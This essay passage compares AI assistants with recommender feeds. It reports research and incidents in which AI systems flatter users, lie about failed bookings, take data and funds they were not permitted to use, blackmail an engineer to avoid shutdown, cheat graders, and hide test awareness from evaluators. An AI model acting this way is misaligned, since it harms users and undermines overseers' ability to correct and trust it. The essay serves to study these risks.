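*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in the A/B test preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, yet OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. Managers gave the good test results more weight than some experts' feeling that the model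 was off.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

This is strong evidence for the lesson, because OpenAI itself says that it launched the model based on users' approval and that this was a mistake. The evidence about the cause is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to conversations that users liked, while OpenAI's account describes several changes that may have contributed. Separating the effects of these changes would require training the same model without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI has not published such a test.

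OpenAI's remedy was also incomplete. The version it restored was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, called too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Facebook's fixes to its feed were partial too, but they took far longer. One likely reason is that users can see flattery in an answer but can't see why a post is at the top of their feed.

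OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good, but the pressure from usage metrics continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

Meta published a more controlled test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in how strongly training rewarded the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant a week later. They say their approach draws on the long history of recommender systems.

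| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. These habits could easily reduce use, even though Meta had chosen hearts as a sign that people would return. The most heavily trained version received about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, a small gain in absolute terms. Han and colleagues preferred the version that gave hearts less weight, so in this case people rejected the version that scored best on the metric.

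### Training on approval can reward influencing the user

A feed can raise engagement by changing its users, and an assistant trained on approval could have a similar incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with users simulated by language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

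The experiment had four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings if the model encouraged them. It learned to do so.
- **Booking.** The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated later answers more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
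- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion a user's question implied.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and described them in the conversation as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language no longer distinguished the trained model from the original.

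Safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead.

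Only some of these results involve influencing the user. In the therapy setting, the model earned approval by pleasing people without needing to change them. The advice setting comes closest to the user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, because the model had to change what users did to get better ratings later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn in training to identify susceptible people if their ratings reward harmful behavior, but they don't show how many real users would give such ratings.

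**When the model can't tell users apart.** A later experiment suggests that targeting depends on what the model knows. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model for empathetic conversation on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied only the share of such users, from none to half, and then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault.

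The original model's answers cleared 34% of the at-fault posters of wrongdoing. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation, and stayed about the same when there were no such users. After training with validation-seekers, the model still distinguished between people who were and weren't at fault about as well as before, but it cleared more people in both groups.

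Asking for honesty made little difference. The figure rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request. When training did reveal what each user wanted, the model behaved more like the one Williams and colleagues trained. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other users.

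Real assistants fall between these two cases, because they can often infer something about a user from the conversation or from stored memories. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

**What real users approve of.** The best evidence from real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could lead someone to believe something false or to leave a moral judgment or personal decision to the assistant. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

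The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which someone had apparently acted on the assistant's words, often with regret, got far fewer. But those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief again got more than average. So ratings may discourage harm only when users notice it, and otherwise reward it.

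This doesn't show that the risky answers caused the approval. People asking for help with a breakup may be more grateful than people debugging code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects. They also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Choosing the answers it rated highest did not much change how common risky answers were. Users can therefore give risky answers higher approval even when the preference model used in training doesn't favor them.

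Sycophancy also has other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A developer who stopped using approval ratings would therefore still have a sycophancy problem. However, the study doesn't cover a live signal like the one OpenAI added, and Zhang and colleagues did find an effect when they changed only the mix of users.

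Experiments provide good evidence that training a model on people's approval can teach it to please them at their own expense. It is still unknown whether any deployed assistant has learned to change people so that they will approve of it.

### Short tests miss slow effects

A two-week test of a feed captures only part of the feed's eventual effect on how often people return. OpenAI described a related problem in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

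*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long randomized trial comparing an assistant that sought a relationship with the user to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking assistant improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over repeated conversations, and after a month there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. A test that measured only mood after the first few conversations would have favored the relationship-seeking version.

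The evidence of slow harm is weaker. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, but lonely or unhappy people may also use chatbots more.

A longer study has the same difficulty. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so later, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being, by about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Less time spent with other people in person explained most of this association.

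However, the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being all in the second survey, so they can't establish which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from that survey. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations in an A/B test takes about 18,000 people per group, by the usual formula. A company whose assistant has a billion users could run such a test, but academics would struggle to.

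The effects can also be good. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a semester-long randomized trial, students who used an AI well-being program became more resilient, and their loneliness fell faster than the control group's. The program was designed for well-being, so the result is weak evidence about a general assistant tuned for approval, but it is evidence against the idea that long use of a chatbot must be harmful.

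Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested that its replacement was colder. Fortune (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of daily users, still used the old model every day. These users had stayed with it longest, so they aren't representative, but a short test on ordinary users would barely have detected them.

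**How companies watch for slow effects.** Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. By November 2025 the company was also looking for discussions of suicide and self-harm, alerting parents in some cases, and suggesting breaks during long sessions. In a sample taken after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

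Such counts can reveal people in trouble, but they don't show whether the assistant contributed. In Anthropic's analysis, the share of rated conversations that risked distorting beliefs or decisions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues similarly could not tell whether the models, the users or people's willingness to confide had changed. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over time.

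Feed companies use long holdouts to measure long-term effects on users, and assistant companies could do the same. A company could keep a randomly chosen group on an older model for a year, then survey both groups to see whether users of the newer model became more dependent or had lower well-being. As with feeds, the company would need to act on the results even if the newer model had higher usage.

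### Websites and sellers adapt to assistants

Publishers and political parties changed their posts to suit Facebook's ranking. Website owners now have a similar reason to tailor their pages to assistants, because an assistant that searches the web may mention only a few sources. This practice is called generative engine optimization, after the 2023 paper *GEO* by Aggarwal and colleagues.

"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" gave a language model the top search results for a question, had it write an answer with citations, and measured how much of the answer drew on each source. It then tested different ways of rewriting the sources. Adding quotations, statistics and citations increased a source's visibility by up to about 40%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, did not help much.

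When the researchers rewrote all the sources at once, the website in fifth place more than doubled its visibility, while the one in first place lost about 30%. Less prominent sites may therefore benefit when many sites adapt. Readers benefit if the added statistics are accurate and relevant, but a model may also favor a page that only looks well researched.

Sellers can use cruder methods to get assistants to recommend their products. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, added a string of mostly meaningless text to the page for a fictional coffee machine. They had found the string by automated trial and error against an open model. The assistant had rarely recommended the machine before, but it often recommended the machine first after they added the text.

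Both experiments used models now several generations old, so the sizes of the effects may have changed. The experiments are good evidence that sellers and websites can gain by adapting, but they don't measure how many do so or how the web has changed as a result. A study of those questions would track the same websites before and after they began to depend on assistants for visitors.

Outsiders can also learn faster by testing an assistant than by testing a feed, because a seller can ask an assistant the same shopping question with a thousand versions of a product page, without involving any customers.

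### What companies say they optimize

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and that it also watches whether they return, because returning shows that the product is useful. But satisfied and compulsive users both return, so OpenAI can't tell them apart by return rate, just as Instagram can't by its count of sessions.

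OpenAI's Model Spec sets a different kind of goal: its models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. A user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec OpenAI's formal framework for how models behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

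These values rule out much of what the updated GPT-4o did. But the Model Spec of April 2025 also discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. Such a document constrains the outer loop only if the company tests for each value and stops a launch when the results are bad. Human agency looks especially hard to test, because someone who has gradually handed over their decisions to an assistant may be satisfied.

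Advertising adds another set of metrics. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and they reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By then ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

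*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model helps choose the ads by interpreting what a user wants over several turns of a conversation and running the auction among advertisers. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to software sponsored by the business, according to its announcement, *Reimagining advertising with AI*. If businesses can compare versions of these agents by sales, they will have their own outer loop, which will select for persuasion.

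OpenAI's advertising principles state that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI could keep the second promise and still pursue a goal of more daily users, like the one in the October 2025 memo. The first promise covers individual answers, but ad revenue could still affect them indirectly, through the choice of model. Bing's search bug raised revenue by making the results worse. If ad revenue counts in launch decisions, A/B tests could similarly favor a model that gives slightly less complete answers, even if no advertiser influenced any of them.

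## Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

Feeds and AI assistants can go through the same cycle of testing and launching, but they are very different software. Some of the differences give developers of assistants safeguards that feed companies never had, and others add dangers that no feed posed, so the precedent is too alarming in some ways and too reassuring in others.

### Developers want assistants to pursue goals

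AI companies deliberately train assistants to pursue goals, which nobody designed X's ranker to do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that these companies are rapidly expanding outcome-based reinforcement learning. In this training, a model carries out a series of steps, such as reading files, editing a program and running it, and earns a reward if the final result is good. Training therefore favors early steps for what they make possible later, which is much closer to the definition of an agent than anything in X's public code.

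In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

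A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour's worth of work, a model that finished half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours would finish 80% of 9-hour tasks and 99% of tasks of about 23 minutes.

The measurement also has known weaknesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going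 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more serious objection is that real work is messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

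The exact number matters little for the comparison with feeds. X's ranker predicts only one post ahead, while even an assistant that could reliably do only an hour of messy work would have to choose many steps based on their later consequences.

Companies are building goal-directed AI on purpose, whereas feeds had their effects with little or no planning. This difference makes the precedent too reassuring. It also slightly weakens the original argument, because nobody needs feeds to show that goal-directed AI might appear by accident when companies are already trying to build it.

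However, the precedent is a warning about goals that developers don't choose. Developers train an assistant to finish the user's task, but the outer loop could also give it the aim of keeping the user coming back, without anyone deciding that it should. The GPT-4o update came close to doing this. An assistant that can plan a day's work would have more ways to pursue that aim than a ranker does, though there is no public evidence that any deployed assistant makes plans to raise its own usage.

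### Assistants can act outside the conversation

A ranker chooses among items that somebody else has made. It could assemble about 9 × 10²⁶ different top tens from 500 candidates, but each would be a list of existing posts. An assistant writes new text, and with the right tools it can also run code, spend money and use accounts.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then began publishing reports of misbehavior by its agents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

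In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The model raised the question of permission in its written reasoning, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned".

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

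These incidents differ from the side effects of feeds. In the hospital case, the problem was how the agent carried out an assigned research task, and this could happen without an A/B test that rewarded higher usage. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can take harmful actions that no ranker could, but weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI's 19 cases come from an unknown number of runs, and the hospital and wallet cases happened in research and testing, not in ordinary use.

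AI agents can take a wider range of actions than recommender systems, so the precedent understates their risks. But a company can also limit what an agent can do. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that traffic for misalignment. A feed company can't take away a ranker's ability to choose posts without switching it off. Agents are also easier to investigate. An agent's log records each step, so investigators can learn a lot from a single case, whereas Facebook needed studies of many users and posts to see what its formula was doing.

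But the logs help only if someone looks at them in time. All four cases that OpenAI disclosed in mid-October dated from June, and it learned of three in August or September. Limits on access also make agents less useful, so a company that sells agents has a reason to loosen those limits.

### Behavior comes from more than user reactions

A ranker learns almost entirely from logs of what people clicked, watched and shared. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge amount of text. They then train it on example conversations and on documents about how it should behave, and reward it according to judgments by people, automated checks or other models. Developers can include users' approval in these rewards, but they don't have to.

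Written principles, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, are the most interesting addition, because a feed company has no comparable way to specify what it wants from a ranker. Kutasov and colleagues tested how far training on such material carries over to new situations. They used fictional dilemmas in which Claude models had sometimes behaved badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

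| Extra training | Similar to the test? | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation | Very | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics | Very | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those | Very | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | Not very | About 1% |

Training a model to copy good behavior helped much less than teaching it the reasons for that behavior. With 1/28 as much text, the advice examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each advice answer to fit the constitution.

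Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

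In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which might have undone it.

Seven months later, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues describe methods that worked unusually well, mostly on a few older models and a limited set of tests, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

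An outer loop can select for safety as well as for engagement, at least where someone has found a good way to measure the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents repeatedly trained a model, measured it on public safety benchmarks and tried to raise its scores. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark not used in the search and in long simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

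Pretraining also brings a danger that feeds don't have. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's blackmail came mainly from pretraining, because Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

On balance, the precedent is too alarming, because developers can shape an assistant before any user rates it, and some of that training carries over. The strongest reason for doubt is that training on principles has to compete with training on rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged this. Developers also have to act on the principles when they launch a model, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o.

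### Users give instructions, and some results can be checked

People generally tell an assistant what they want, whereas someone who opens a feed usually gives no instructions, so the ranker has to guess from their past behavior. For some requests, the developer can also check the assistant's result without asking the user, for example by using software to run a program against a set of tests or verify a mathematical proof. Flattering the user doesn't help an assistant pass these checks.

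Training with checkable rewards has been very effective. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, where correct answers are easy to verify.

Tasks that need judgment are harder to reward. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But developers can't run a set of tests on advice about a marriage, so for requests like that they have to rely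 on ratings by users, paid raters or other models.

Models can also cheat on checkable tasks, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a model can honestly solve 30% of its tasks, and each solution earns 1 point. Cheating also earns 1 point if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader catches it. Honest work then scores higher on average only if the grader catches more than 70% of cheating attempts. If the tasks become harder and the model can honestly solve only 10%, the grader has to catch more than 90%. Developers who train models on harder tasks therefore need better graders to keep cheating from scoring higher than honest work.

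Real graders do miss misconduct. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the misconduct and marked some of the responses as correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that earlier training probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on METR's tasks. In the most recent incident on OpenAI's list, from 6 October 2026, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

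Feed rankers are gamed mostly by creators, who learn slowly and from outside what the ranker rewards. An assistant in training can itself find and exploit a flaw in its grader, and developers then reinforce that behavior without knowing it.

Instructions and checks make AI assistants less risky than the precedent of recommender systems suggests when a sound test can judge the work, as in much of programming. They give little protection in open-ended conversation, where assistants most resemble recommendation feeds. For long tasks with weak graders, assistants may even be riskier than the precedent suggests.

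### A model may recognize a test

A ranker has no information about whether anyone is measuring it, so it scores posts in an A/B test the same way it would after launch. An assistant, however, reads a safety test as text and may recognize from the wording that the situation is artificial.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for this in the numbers a model computes internally. They trained one copy of the model to describe these numbers in ordinary language, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain real information about the model's internal state, though it could still mislead a human reader. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions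 revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and never in ones it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, developers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate.

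Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it has detected that it is being tested, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers have some countermeasures. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness that it was being evaluated, by changing the model's internal numbers while it ran. METR concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but METR relied partly on an AI's review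 of the model's written reasoning.

This difference makes the precedent too reassuring, although a model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. In an A/B test the users and their requests are real, so the model has nothing artificial to recognize, and the approval and usage figures stay accurate. But the safety tests that should stop a bad launch may become unreliable. A company could then have good data on what its users like but poor data on what its model might do, which would make it easier for the outer loop to override a safety concern.

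### Subscriptions, business customers and advertising

Large feeds earn most of their money from advertising, and more time in a feed usually means more ads. Assistants have several sources of income. OpenAI describes advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for companies, and pay-per-use access for developers.

Suppose each answer costs the company 1 cent to produce. The other prices in this example are also invented.

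| Source of income | Monthly profit at 200 answers | Monthly profit at 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription at $20 a month | $18 | $10 |
| Ads worth 2 cents per answer | $2 | $10 |
| Business customer paying 3 cents per answer | $4 | $20 |

With a flat subscription, the company earns less from someone who uses the assistant more, so it has no direct reason to prolong conversations. Business customers who pay by use are more profitable to the company the more they use the assistant, but they see the bill and can ask whether the work was worth the money. Advertising is the only one of these revenue sources that rewards the company for extra conversation while the user spends only time.

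Advertising in ChatGPT has kept growing since it reached $1 billion in August 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the annualized rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualized rate is projected from a short period, so the latest figure may reflect a temporary shopping peak.

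Ad income of $3 billion a year works out to $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount as 96 users do through ads. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to turn free users into subscribers and, at present, a weaker one to keep any particular free user talking. The balance could change if ad income per person keeps growing.

The precedent is somewhat too alarming because AI assistants are funded partly by subscriptions. But a subscription company still needs people to renew, and users who are merely attached to the assistant renew too. Netflix, which charges subscriptions, also tests changes to its product. The figures for ad income are good evidence of how OpenAI's incentives are changing, but no published experiment compares an assistant's behavior under different ways of earning money.

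### Users depend less on one another

People stay on Facebook or X partly because other people are there. Anyone who leaves loses contact with them, so a platform can make its feed much worse before many users leave. An assistant is just as useful to someone whose friends have never tried it, and a dissatisfied user can ask a competitor's assistant the same question. Stored memories, habit and attachment make leaving an assistant harder, but they don't depend on other people using it.

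Creators also have less influence on what an assistant produces, because it writes its own answers. Creators take months to adapt to a change in a feed's formula, while an assistant's answers change as soon as its developer changes the model. OpenAI could therefore undo most of the GPT-4o update in about a day, but a feed company that restores an old formula still has creators who learned to write for the new one.

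Experiments should also be more informative for assistants than for feeds, because assistant users are less connected to each other. Tests that change one person's feed miss the effect of ranking on what authors post. If one person's assistant has little effect on what other people's assistants write, a year-long holdout would capture most of what the assistant does to its users.

The assistant's surroundings do adapt to some extent. Websites and sellers have a reason to write for assistants, and advertisers follow users, much as they do on a feed. Advertising money can then pay for a free service that attracts more users. People also paste assistants' answers into emails, articles and schoolwork that others read, so a slant in one widely used model could reach people who never use it. A holdout experiment would not detect that effect, because both groups would read the same articles.

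AI assistants have weaker network effects than recommender systems, so the precedent overstates the risk, but the evidence for this is thin. The argument is mostly inferred from how the products work, because researchers have measured how creators respond to feeds over time but have not yet done the same for assistants.

### The differences compared

| Difference | Effect on the precedent | Strength of the evidence |
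| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers train assistants to pursue goals | Too reassuring | Strong that they do; no public evidence that an assistant plans to raise its own usage |
| Assistants can run code and use accounts | Too reassuring | Strong that harmful actions happen; weak on how often |
| Training includes text and written principles | Mostly too alarming | Moderate and mixed; some training carries over, but much of it does not |
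| Users give instructions, and some results can be checked | Too alarming for work with sound tests; possibly too reassuring where graders are weak | Strong for programming and mathematics; weak for open-ended advice |
| A model may recognize a test | Too reassuring | Moderate that it happens; weak on how much it changes behavior |
| Subscriptions and business customers bring in money | Somewhat too alarming, less so as advertising grows | Good on ad income; weak on how income affects behavior |
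| Users and creators depend less on one another | Too alarming | Weak; mostly reasoning from how the products work |
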